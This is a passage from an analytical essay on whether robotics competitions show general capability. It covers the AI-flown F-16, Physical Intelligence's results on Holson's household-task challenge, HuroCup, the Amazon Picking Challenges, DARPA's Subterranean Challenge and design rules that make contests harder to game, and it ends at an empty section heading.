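These flights are much better evidence that AI can control a fighter near another aircraft than the 2020 result was. The AI flew a real aircraft instead of a simulated one, and a collision would have killed people. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. But that was still 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes, so the flights did not test the tactic that had beaten Banger.

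The Air Force and DARPA did not announce a winner, so it also remained unclear whether the AI could beat a human pilot in the air. Ryan Hefron, who was running the programme by then, told reporters that this question missed much of what the team had tested. He said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024). In May 2024, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the cockpit of the AI-piloted F-16. His flight is good evidence that officials trusted the aircraft and its safeguards, but not that the AI would win a fight.

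## General-purpose models trained on the announced tasks: the Humanoid Olympic Games

The roboticist Benjie Holson found the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games disappointing. He enjoyed the fighting robots, but thought people mostly wanted robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he published a challenge, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with 15 household tasks and a medal for the first team to complete each one. By late December one company, Physical Intelligence, had completed most of them.

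Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots, further trained a general-purpose model on each of Holson's tasks. This was preparation for the test, like the route editing in the desert race, but the same method worked for doors, socks and frying pans.

### Fifteen chores

Holson wanted tasks that existing methods could not do. The usual method was learning from demonstration, in which a person steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Holson thought this worked for towels and T-shirts because folding them takes little force, requires only a hand that opens and closes, and tolerates errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. The robots generally had no sense of touch, and their operators could not feel how hard the robots were pushing, so he chose tasks that seemed to need force, touch or skilful fingers.

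The table shows who had completed each task by the time Holson announced a second round in 2026. PI stands for Physical Intelligence.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
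| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Unlock a door with a key (PI, from an easier start) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (PI) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

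Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. An industrial orange-peeling machine, for example, would not count. Holson demonstrated the tasks himself and gave robots ten times as long as he had taken. He reserved the right to reject entries that went against the spirit of the challenge.

These rules excluded remote operators like those in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. But teams could practise the exact task, film in their own laboratories and make as many attempts as they liked.

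### The December 2025 entry

Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company's account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), supports a count of 10. The eleventh task is probably peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Holson had ruled out tools, so the company did not count it.

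Whether the robot completed the key task is also debatable. Holson wanted someone to drop the keyring into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. He later listed a one-handed version of the original task as unclaimed. Physical Intelligence said the dress shirt task was physically impossible for its robot because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

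Most of the work was collecting demonstrations, which took under nine hours for most tasks and about eight for the sock task. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and their average score was 72% when unfinished attempts received partial credit. The company did not state how many trials these averages came from.

A robot this unreliable can still win a medal, because a team needs only one good video. With a 52% success rate, the probability of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97%. Even with a 10% success rate, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. Behnke's warning about "proof by video" applies here too.

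Physical Intelligence also tried the same approach with a standard vision-language model, which handles images and text but has had no training on robots, in place of its own base model, π0.6. This version completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress, so a few hours of demonstrations were not enough by themselves. The robots depended on what π0.6 had already learned from other robot tasks. The comparison does not show how general that knowledge was, since some of those earlier tasks may have closely resembled Holson's.

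### What fine-tuning changes and what it keeps

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on data for a particular task. π0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google built the first model of this kind, RT-2, in 2023. Google took a model that already understood text and images and trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations, until it could respond to an instruction with a string of numbers. These gave the gripper's next position, its angle and how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, sent a new picture and received the next string.

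Teaching π0.6 to turn a sock inside out takes four steps:

1. An operator steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements.
2. Engineers take a copy of π0.6, including everything it has learned from other tasks.
3. Training software shows the copy moments from the recordings and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to what the operator did next.
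4. The team tries the result on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper on a later Physical Intelligence model, give the training goal for models of this type. In words, the software looks for the weights that maximise:

average of log P(operator's next movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

The original training and fine-tuning can use the same goal, but the software takes the average over different recordings. These cover many tasks and several kinds of robot in the original training, and one task in fine-tuning.

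The models for all ten tasks started from the same weights and were trained with the same method. Nobody had to write a plan for handling a sock, whereas teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge wrote one for each valve and drill. But each task needed its own recordings and produced its own version of the model. A robot that had to both open doors and make sandwiches would have needed a person or other software to switch between versions.

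### What Holson got wrong

Holson had expected teams to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two and silver and gold tasks over the next six months. He thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his announcement of the second round, he wrote that teams had finished nearly all the tasks "about a year and three months faster" than he expected. His longest forecast was 3 to 10 years for the dress shirt, and nobody had claimed that medal.

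Holson had also misjudged what hardware the tasks would need. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him explaining that he thought spreading peanut butter would need force feedback, and that keys and socks would need hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence used cameras and simple pincer grippers for all of them. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist lets the robot "kind of see forces". As it spreads peanut butter, it can judge how hard it is pressing from how much the knife bends and the bread squashes.

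Holson chose the tasks because he thought they would force roboticists to develop better touch and better hands. When a robot turned a key without either, it showed that some household work needs them less than he had expected, not that robots had gained them.

His view of hands was more accurate for the orange, which the company's gripper could not peel. But a robot from the Chinese company Robot Era later peeled one without tools in 1 minute and 47 seconds, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*.

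### Was this teaching to the test?

There is a good case that the company was teaching to the test. Holson had announced the tasks, and the company spent hours rehearsing each one, much as learner drivers once rehearsed published test routes. Holson warned in Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

Some of the tasks were also easy to pass without doing the job well. Several commenters thought the cleaning robots were just waving a sponge around. For the second round, Holson added a large ketchup spill that the robot must remove without leaving residue. He also added hammering a nail, which humanoids at the Beijing games in August 2026 struggled to do, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

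The counterargument is that the company did little for each task. It had not chosen the tasks, and it completed ten of them in about three months without making them a major research project. π0.6 was useful for every task the company tried, unlike the Red Team's laser scans of the Mojave. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring skills efficiently also supports this argument, because nine hours of data per task is a measure of how efficiently the model acquired each skill.

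Ten varied tasks chosen by an outsider are fairly strong evidence that the training method is general, but weak evidence that any one of the resulting robots is, because each robot was tested on the task it had practised. A household that bought the sock-turning robot would get a robot for that one task, and it might work only in good light. A robotics company with access to π0.6 could reasonably expect to teach it another task within weeks.

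Holson shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, but he did not treat the problem as solved.

### The cost of each further task

The cost of adding another task is a direct way to measure how general a method is. If the base model costs F to build and each task costs c to add, then:

cost of n tasks = F + n × c

Narrow engineering keeps c high because each new task needs its own design, whereas a general method should keep c low even when a new task is unlike the earlier ones. At nine hours of demonstrations each, Holson's ten tasks would have needed 90 hours.

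However, c also depends on how varied the conditions are. Holson estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data. If the first step is to cope with other tables and other socks, nine hours becomes 90. If the next is to work in most homes, 90 becomes 900. Ten tasks would then take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one operator. These steps are only illustrations, but they show why a low c means little unless the developer also states under what conditions the robot can do the task.

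In 2026, developers reported training robots on new tasks with less data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a model that needed about one hour of robot data for each result, and in some tests a tenth of the task-specific data its predecessor had needed. The Robot Report gives its average success rate as 99%, compared with 64% for earlier models on the same tasks. In August the company announced GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, with no further training. IoT Tech News (2026) notes that GEN-1.5's success rates were modest and the tasks were short and simple.

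These figures are hard to compare with Physical Intelligence's nine hours because the tasks were different. The sock task allows a closer comparison. Machine Heart reports that Robot Era used 120 demonstrations for it, 32% fewer than Physical Intelligence's 176. That is a useful gain, though on only one task.

### Unfamiliar homes and untrained tasks

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a single model that does many tasks without separate fine-tuning. Ai and colleagues tested it on three chores from Holson's list: the sandwich, the inside-out T-shirt and the door. It closely matched the versions of π0.6 that the company had fine-tuned for each chore, so a robot with π0.7 would not need to switch models between them. But the model's general training data now included these chores, so the result was still no evidence about tasks outside that data.

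Other experiments in the paper did test this, by taking robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data and giving them sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models. This is the kind of test that Holson's videos lacked, although it did not include his harder chores, such as using a key.

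The team also tried tasks for which it had collected no robot data. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for it to do reliably from one instruction, so a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer". As in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a human supplied part of the competence. But the team then used the coaching sessions to train software to give the commands, and on five tasks this worked about as well as the live coach.

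Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A system that had only memorised its demonstrations would do very badly on new tasks, so even 60% is good evidence of some generality. A contest that announces its tasks in advance would not reveal the drop on new tasks.

One experiment tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot. Physical Intelligence had collected its shirt-folding data mostly on small, light robots, and had no laundry data for the pair of large industrial arms used in the test. The model folded shirts with those arms successfully 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with the arms either, did about equally well by remote control.

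It is hard to be sure that a task is new to a model with so much training data. When researchers looked for the source of π0.7's skill with the air fryer, they found two relevant recordings, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. One showed a robot pushing an air fryer closed, and the other showed a robot putting a plastic bottle inside one. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that this is what generalisation is. They are right that the difference hardly matters to a user who wants a cooked potato, but it matters more for predicting failures, because a remix can work only if the training data contains suitable parts.

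A further experiment supports the claim that varied data helped. The team trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied data did much worse on new tasks.

### Reliability over a full shift

A household robot's long-run reliability matters as much as the range of tasks it can do, because one that succeeds half the time would make a lot of mess. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use fine-tuned versions of π0.6 commercially. Ultra's robot packed customer orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of working time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. Weave's laundry-folding robot ran autonomously 92% of the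 time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

GEN-1 has the longest runs without help. Elite Robots (2026), which worked with Generalist AI on the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and 200 box foldings with no human intervention. If 1.5% of box foldings needed help, the chance of completing 200 in a row without it would be only about 5%. These results are much stronger than a single uncut video, but each comes from repeating one task.

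The most reliable robots were therefore those trained for a single job, while π0.7 had the best evidence of breadth but was less reliable on new tasks. Businesses were still choosing the specialised approach in October 2026, when Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other companies. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload demonstrations of their own task, fine-tune a model, test it and collect more data where it fails. One customer, Almond, took four days to train a robot this way to smooth the edges of a part used in building the robot itself.

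## Design features that made a challenge better evidence of generality

Physical Intelligence had about three months to train its robots on Holson's published chores. Organisers of some other contests made this kind of preparation less useful, for example by hiding the objects until the day of the run or by making one robot compete in many events.

In the formula for false passes, a design feature helps if it makes incompetent systems less likely to pass and leaves competent ones about as likely as before. Organisers have rarely measured either probability. Much of the case for these features rests on the opinions of organisers, who had reason to think well of their own rules. The evidence from Amazon's warehouse contests and DARPA's underground searches is better because some teams ran their own experiments.

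### One robot for eight events

HuroCup, a contest for small humanoids that Anderson and colleagues helped run, began in 2002 with a sprint, an obstacle run and penalty kicks. By 2009 it had added basketball, weightlifting, climbing, carrying a load over uneven ground, and a 42.195-metre "marathon". Each team entered one robot, which had to work without human help, and the organisers added up its scores from all eight events.

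*HuroCup*, a history of the contest by Baltes, Tu and colleagues, who helped organise it, explains that at any single task a humanoid will always lose to a machine built for it. A robot on wheels can deliver office mail faster and more cheaply than one on legs. Legs and arms are worth having only if the same robot must also mow the lawn and wash the dishes.

Adding up the scores changes what special hardware is worth. With eight events, a device pays off only if:

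points gained in one event > total points lost in the other seven

Suppose a stronger throwing motor earns a robot 10 extra points in basketball, but its weight lowers the robot's score by 2 points in each of the seven other events. The robot ends up 4 points worse off overall, though the motor would clearly be worth adding in a contest with only basketball.

Baltes and colleagues report that teams at first fitted powerful wrist motors for basketball, but that the motors hurt the robots' performance in other events, especially the running events, and few teams still used them in 2015. Anderson and colleagues had written in 2011 that teams rarely tried such motors. Baltes and Anderson helped write both accounts, and neither includes a count of the motors or a test of one robot with and without them. The explanation is plausible, since extra weight in the arms makes any walking robot harder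 to balance, but the organisers observed the effect and did not measure it.

The organisers also designed some individual events so that one strong part was not enough to win. In weightlifting, the robot had to walk 30 centimetres with the weight held low and another 30 with it overhead. Without the walking requirement, teams could have won by buying the strongest shoulder motors.

A total score can still rank a narrow robot above a broader one. A robot that scores 10 points in each of five events and nothing in the other three gets 50, while one that scores 6 in all eight gets 48. Organisers who want breadth could require a minimum score in each event.

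Very broad tasks are also hard to judge. From 1997, the robot contests of the AI association AAAI included serving snacks to an audience, and registering for and taking part in a conference. No robot could do all of this, so the organisers encouraged teams to show whichever part they had worked on. Anderson and colleagues say this made the entrants extremely difficult to compare.

### Gates and holes instead of a ban

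In 2004, roughly half the HuroCup teams used infrared distance sensors in the obstacle run. These sensors detect light reflected from whatever is in front of them, so they find walls easily. The organisers wanted robots to find obstacles by vision, as people do. They added holes, which robots had to avoid, and gates, which robots could crawl through, instead of banning the sensors. Infrared sensors do not easily detect either obstacle.

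Anderson and colleagues say that fewer teams then used infrared, and that few complained when the organisers banned it in 2009. But Baltes and colleagues date the ban to 2005 and say it followed "some heated discussion". If they are right, the new obstacles had at most a year to change what teams did, and the ban may account for most of the drop in infrared use. Adding the obstacles was still a sound idea, for the same reason as the micromouse organisers' decision to move the goal.

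### Familiar products on a familiar shelf

Amazon's first Picking Challenge, held in Seattle in 2015, tested whether robots could do the work of warehouse staff who take products off shelves. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 products from 12 bins without human help. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* that the products came from a set of 25 that the teams knew in advance. Each robot also received a text file listing the products in each bin.

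Team RBO, from the Technical University of Berlin, won with 148 points out of 190. MIT came second with 88, and about half of the 26 teams scored nothing.

RBO's robot picked things up with a suction cup attached to an ordinary vacuum cleaner. This avoided the difficult problem of deciding where to put each finger, because a cup needs only one spot it can seal against. The robot could lift every product except a wire-mesh pencil cup. The team did not use motion planning, in which software works out a collision-free path before the arm moves. Amazon had designed the shelf so that people could reach into it easily, and simple movements guided by the robot's sensors were enough.

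The vision software was more specialised. In *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*, Eppner, Höfer and colleagues explain that their software measured features such as a product's colour and its height within the bin, and relied on information about the shelf and the few products each bin could contain. They argue that solving the most general version of a problem may be unnecessary.

Suction would be useful in almost any warehouse, so the engineering defence of Moonlight Flash's sensors also applies to it. The vision software would have needed new training examples for each new product, and the 2015 contest did not test whether the team could provide them quickly.

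### New products 45 minutes before the run

Amazon's 2017 challenge in Nagoya tested whether robots could handle unfamiliar products. Half of the products in each run came from a set of 40 that the teams had practised with, and the other half were new. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that teams received the products 45 minutes before each run, though the team from MIT and Princeton recalled 30 minutes. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017) notes that teams also earned bonus points for handling the new products.

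The winning team, from the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, photographed each new product in seven positions, which took about seven minutes for the whole set. Software cut the product out of each photograph, and a person checked the result. The team then fine-tuned its vision network on the old and new pictures until shortly before the run. Each pass through the pictures took 130 seconds, and the team usually had time for 13.

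The second-placed team, NimbRo, put each product on a turntable that took 20 pictures in ten seconds. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues, 2018) explains that software pasted these pictures into photographs of crowded bins, so that the network learned to recognise partly hidden products. The team later tested how well the network's outlines matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The network scored 0.72 with this method and 0.38 when trained on pictures of single products in an empty container.

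MIT and Princeton did no retraining. Their network compared the robot's camera image with product photographs and chose the closest match. The team also published the clearest measurement of what unseen objects add to a test, in *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter* (2017). The networks had to identify a product from 20 candidates, half of them familiar and half new:

| Network | Correct on familiar products | Correct on new products |
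|---|---|---|
| Specialised in familiar products | 99.7% | 29.5% |
| Designed for new products | 56.8% | 82.1% |
| Both, with software to choose between them | 93.6% | 77.5% |

In a contest with only familiar products, the specialised network would have been far ahead, although it misidentified most of the new ones. Mixing the two kinds only partly solves the problem, because the ranking depends on the proportions. If each kind counts for half, the network designed for new products leads by 69.5% to 64.6%. In the team's own mixed test, where familiar products made up about two thirds of the images, judging by the scores, the specialised network led by 78.1% to 64.6%. Organisers should therefore report the score on new objects separately.

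The new rule also affected how teams built their robots. In 2016, NimbRo picked up every product by suction but had developed special movements for some of them. For 2017, the team added a mechanical finger in case suction failed on a new product, and wrote a general method that usually placed the suction cup as far as possible from the product's edges.

The challenge still allowed some shortcuts. Amazon supplied the products' weights, and the leading teams put scales under their containers to check what the robot had lifted. With the weights and a plain green background, MIT and Princeton's recognition became nearly perfect, so the results do not show how well robots could identify new products by sight alone. Warehouses can also keep a list of weights, so the method was fair for Amazon's purpose. But relying on weights can make a capable robot fail. After an electrical fault the night before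 one run, NimbRo's robot had the wrong weights and put back nearly everything it picked up.

The 2015 and 2017 contests are not a controlled experiment, because the tasks, the teams and the available vision software all changed between them. The comparison of networks is stronger evidence because it tested the same networks on both kinds of product.

### Unknown courses underground

Amazon's robots handled new objects in a familiar container, whereas robots in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge searched unfamiliar places for familiar objects. DARPA wanted robots that could quickly map a collapsed mine or a cave for rescuers about to enter. The competing robots had to find items such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors, and report each one's position to within 5 metres.

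DARPA told teams beforehand what types of object to expect (*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments*, 2021). But no team member could enter the course before or during the contest, according to *NeBula* (2021), a paper about Team CoSTAR's robots. The first rounds took place in separate kinds of environment. The final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, combined tunnels, an urban underground and caves on one course, so a robot that could manage only smooth floors, or only wide passages, would have missed much of the course.

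DARPA also limited guessing by allowing each team only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects in the final. A team with one correct report in ten would have earned four or five points in total.

The early results suggest that winning in one environment did not reliably predict winning in the next. Team Explorer won the tunnel round in 2019, with CoSTAR second. The Robot Report notes that they swapped places in the urban round six months later, when CoSTAR scored 16 points to Explorer's 11. DARPA said that teams whose robots could move between floors found more objects in that round. However, CoSTAR may have improved between the rounds.

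Explorer may also have had a local advantage in the tunnels. Robohub's *The DARPA SubT Challenge* reports that the team, partly from Pittsburgh, scouted the location beforehand and practised in a nearby mine that is open to tourists. Teams that are kept off a course can still learn about the area. Organisers can keep the location secret, but they still need a new site for every contest, which is expensive when the site is a mine.

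### Limiting and measuring human help

The Subterranean Challenge also limited each team to one human supervisor, whereas teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge could have any number of operators. Rock blocked radio signals over much of the course, so DARPA did not need the timed blackouts it had used in 2015. Holson and the HuroCup organisers allowed no human control during a run. Baltes and colleagues say that HuroCup turned down proposals for remote-controlled robots, even though they might have been more exciting to watch.

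One supervisor can still contribute a lot. In the underground final, Team MARBLE scored 18 points. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that seven of the 18 objects came from images sent back by the robots' cameras, and that the supervisor intervened manually five times. The radio link had worked better than the team expected. Using MARBLE's score to judge how well robots recognise objects would therefore require accounting for those seven points.

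Organisers can also measure human help by running the same robots with and without it. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison over 16 outdoor search missions, using robots from CSIRO Data61, an Australian team that had tied for the top score in the final. With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety problems. In routine conditions, the scores were similar. The operators therefore helped most when something unusual happened, so their contribution might never show in a short, easy contest.

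Banning human help makes a challenge less like real use, where many robots will have a supervisor. A fire service, for example, might reasonably care more about a robot's score with an operator. Organisers can avoid having to choose by reporting scores both with and without an operator.

### Leaving sizes and colours open

HuroCup's rules deliberately leave measurements and colours imprecise, so a team that tunes its software to an exact line width takes a risk. Under these rules, the soccer team that complained about an extra 2 millimetres in 1999 would have had no valid complaint. In the climbing event, the gaps between the ladder's rungs vary from 10 to 20 centimetres and differ between runs, so the robot has to look for the next rung.

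The organisers do not report measuring whether this made robots more adaptable, but an accident at the first Amazon contest shows how sensitive robots could be to small differences. The rubber duck on the product list only sometimes arrived in a plastic bag, and Correll and colleagues say the bag dramatically affected the robots' vision. The organisers let each team choose which version to use. This was fair to the teams, but it removed a variation that a warehouse robot would have to handle.

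Variation can also make a contest unfair if one team gets an easier version than another. Amazon gave the 2017 finalists different sets of products and tried to make the sets equally difficult. *Improving robotics competitions for real-world evaluation of AI* (Anderson, Baltes and Tu, 2009) proposed mixed reality, in which physical robots work with partly virtual surroundings, to make conditions easier to control and repeat.

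### Counting every run

Several runs can show whether a robot is reliable, but only if the organisers count the failures too. The table compares a robot that succeeds in 90% of its runs with one that succeeds in 50%, assuming the runs are independent.

| Rule for passing | 90% robot passes | 50% robot passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed in a single run | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Succeed at least once in five runs | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 |
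| Succeed in all five runs | 59% | 3% | 19 |
| Succeed in at least four of five runs | 92% | 19% | 4.9 |

If only the best of five runs counts, a pass is almost no evidence of reliability. Requiring all five runs to succeed gives the strongest evidence, but the better robot would then fail 41% of the time. Requiring four successes out of five is a reasonable compromise.

RBO's own tests show that a single run can be a misleading measure of a robot's performance. The team re-created all five of the 2015 shelf arrangements and ran its robot under contest conditions. Over ten trials, the robot averaged 117.6 points, about 30 below its winning score of 148, with a standard deviation of 29.2. Only one trial, at 72 points, fell below MIT's score of 88, so the win was fairly secure against that score, though MIT's robot might also have done better or worse on another day.

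In 2017, the storing task, the picking task and the combined final had three different winners. MIT and Princeton won the storing task and were the only team to put away all 20 products, but they came fifth of eight in the final. The Australian team's robot succeeded in 33 of its 52 grasps in the final, or 63%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way because there were so few attempts. The team later ran the robot for 7.2 hours and recorded 622 successes in 863 attempts, or 72%, which narrows the margin to about 3 points. This longer test used mostly familiar products and left out the mesh pencil cup, so the higher rate does not show that the robot had improved. During the test, people had to correct the robot's mistakes ten times, and a drive belt slipped once.

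Physical contests, including the DARPA Robotics Challenge, rarely leave time for this, but simulation takes less time. In 2020, DARPA held a virtual cave round with no human input during the runs, and the winner scored 169 points. Each course had at most 20 objects, so if each object was worth one point, this score must combine several runs. However, the cave simulation has the same limits as the AlphaDogfight simulation.

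To learn about generality as well as reliability, organisers also need to change the course between runs.

### New tasks each year

A robot built narrowly for the last contest loses some of its advantage when organisers change the task every year. Behnke argued in 2006 that rules must become more demanding as robots improve. That year RoboCup added RoboCup@Home, a league for robots in a living-room setting. Organisers can easily vary the task in a home by moving the furniture or choosing another chore, without building a new arena.

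HuroCup has a longer published record of such changes. The winner of its first marathon, in 2007, took 37 minutes and 30 seconds to cover 42.195 metres indoors. A year later the winning time was 4 minutes and 35 seconds. By 2015 the race was ten times as long and held outdoors, and the taped track had gaps where robots had to read arrows to find the next section. The organisers lengthened the race because better batteries had let robots finish the shorter one with an ordinary walk, so teams no longer had to develop a walk that saved energy.

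These changes made the marathon a broader test, but they also meant that nobody could tell from the winning times alone how much better a 2015 robot was than one from 2008. Organisers could keep one old task unchanged alongside the new ones to allow comparison, but teams would then have a reason to keep specialising in it.

Tasks can also become too hard. HuroCup postponed a climbing wall and used a ladder instead, partly because the wall required changes to the robot that would have made it perform worse in most other events. Behnke warned that a hopeless challenge attracts no entrants.

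### Letting judges reject an entry

Organisers cannot foresee every shortcut, so some give judges the power to exclude an entry that follows the rules but defeats their purpose. DARPA's chief judge had this power in 2004, the soccer simulation league had a similar general rule, and Holson reserved the same right. This power may discourage teams from building such entries, but nobody can count how many it has prevented.

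Giving judges discretion makes results depend more on their opinions. Anderson and colleagues recall that entrants in the early AAAI contests had to explain why their performance was due to good science and not to loopholes or last-minute fixes. A judge who excludes a popular entry may also have to defend the decision in public. Discretion is therefore most useful for shortcuts that organisers discover too late to change the task. If organisers publish the reasons for a decision, they can revise the task to rule out the shortcut before the next contest.

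### The features compared

| Feature | Shortcut it makes less useful | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many events for one robot | Hardware for a single event | Organisers' observations | Very broad tasks are hard to compare |
| Unseen objects | Memorising the objects | Measured: one network fell from 99.7% to 29.5% | Sets may differ in difficulty |
| Unseen courses | Maps and rehearsal | Indirect: the ranking changed between sites | A new site each time |
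| Limits on human help | Operators who do the hard part | Measured: robots found more with an operator | Less like supervised use |
| Loose specifications | Tuning to exact sizes and colours | Organisers' opinion | Disputes about fairness |
| Counting every run | One lucky success | Measured: the 2015 winner averaged 30 points less | Time and money |
| New tasks each year | Reusing last year's narrow design | Organisers' opinion | Results are hard to compare between years |
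| Judges' discretion | Loopholes that nobody foresaw | No direct evidence | Results depend on opinion |

### Start with the cheapest system that would pass

Organisers do not need every feature, because each one blocks a different shortcut. They can choose between them by working through the task as a team that only wanted to win would:

1. Write down the competence that a pass should show, including the range of conditions.
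2. Describe the cheapest system that would pass under the draft rules. Include everything a team could do beforehand and any help it could give during the run.
3. Ask whether that system would have the competence. If not, find the feature of the task that lets it pass.
4. Change that feature, preferably without banning a type of machine, and return to the second step.
5. Stop when the cheapest passing system needs the competence. Then check that a system known to have it, such as a person, can still pass.
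6. Publish a list of what the task does not test.

Suppose a challenge is meant to test whether a robot can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the draft task is to clear 12 listed objects in a kitchen that teams can visit. The simplest system that could pass is a fixed arm that repeats recorded movements. That arm fails if the organisers choose the kitchen and arrange the objects on the day, but a mobile robot trained on the 12 objects could pass. The organisers can then replace the objects with others bought that morning. A team might respond by having a remote operator point to each object, so the organisers cut the connection. A robot that succeeds one time in five could still pass if it had enough attempts, so they require four successes in five attempts, each in a different kitchen. The simplest system that passes must now find and move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.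 It may still be unable to wash a plate or avoid a child, and the organisers should say so.

The procedure depends on how well the organisers can imagine a simple solution. Even Holson, an experienced roboticist, misjudged what his own tasks required. A trial round with a small prize can reveal what the organisers missed, as Amazon's first contest did by showing how much a robot could do with a vacuum cleaner. The simplest system that can pass also changes with technology. In 2017, learning to recognise new products in 45 minutes took a specially prepared vision system and several graphics cards. Current AI models can recognise many products without extra training, so organisers who reuse the 2017 rules would have to work out the simplest passing system again.

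## How long practical ability took to follow the wins

Even with careful rules, organisers can only predict what a pass will mean. Older contests also have a record of what happened afterwards. If the winning machines had been close to doing a real job, one might expect customers to have been paying for that job within a few years.

### From the contests to paid work

A reasonable end point for driverless cars is the first paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reached it around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, ten years after it started as Google's self-driving car project (Waymo, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, 2020). Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that a few hundred invited customers began riding without safety drivers that summer, under nondisclosure agreements. Waymo opened the driverless service to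 the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020), exactly 15 years after the desert race.

A different end point would change the gap by years. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a small Waymo car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. That ride came ten years after the desert race, but it was a single demonstration. Even in 2020, before the service opened to the public, only 5–10% of Waymo's rides were driverless.

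For humanoids, the end point is a multi-year contract under which a customer pays for a robot's work. Sacra's *Agility's RaaS Turns Robots Into Labor* dates the logistics company GXO's contract for Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, to June 2024. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) lists it as the first multi-year deal of its kind. Digit carries totes, which are plastic boxes for goods, at a GXO warehouse in Georgia.

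For picking, the gap ends when a robot regularly handles varied products in a working warehouse, and that date is much harder to establish. Amazon has item-handling robots called Sparrow and Cardinal, according to Sacra's *Amazon Crowds Out Agility Robotics*. It unveiled Sparrow in November 2022, but a company can unveil a robot long before the robot does regular work. Other companies may have reached this point earlier.

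| Contest | End point | Gap | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race, October 2005 | Paid driverless rides, 2019 | About 14 years | About 4,000 cars |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Paid driverless rides, 2019 | About 12 years | About 4,000 cars |
| Robotics Challenge finals, June 2015 | Multi-year humanoid contract, June 2024 | 9 years | Low thousands of working humanoids |
| Amazon contests, 2015–2017 | Sparrow unveiled, November 2022 | 5 to 7 years, uncertain | Unclear |

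### How much work the machines do now

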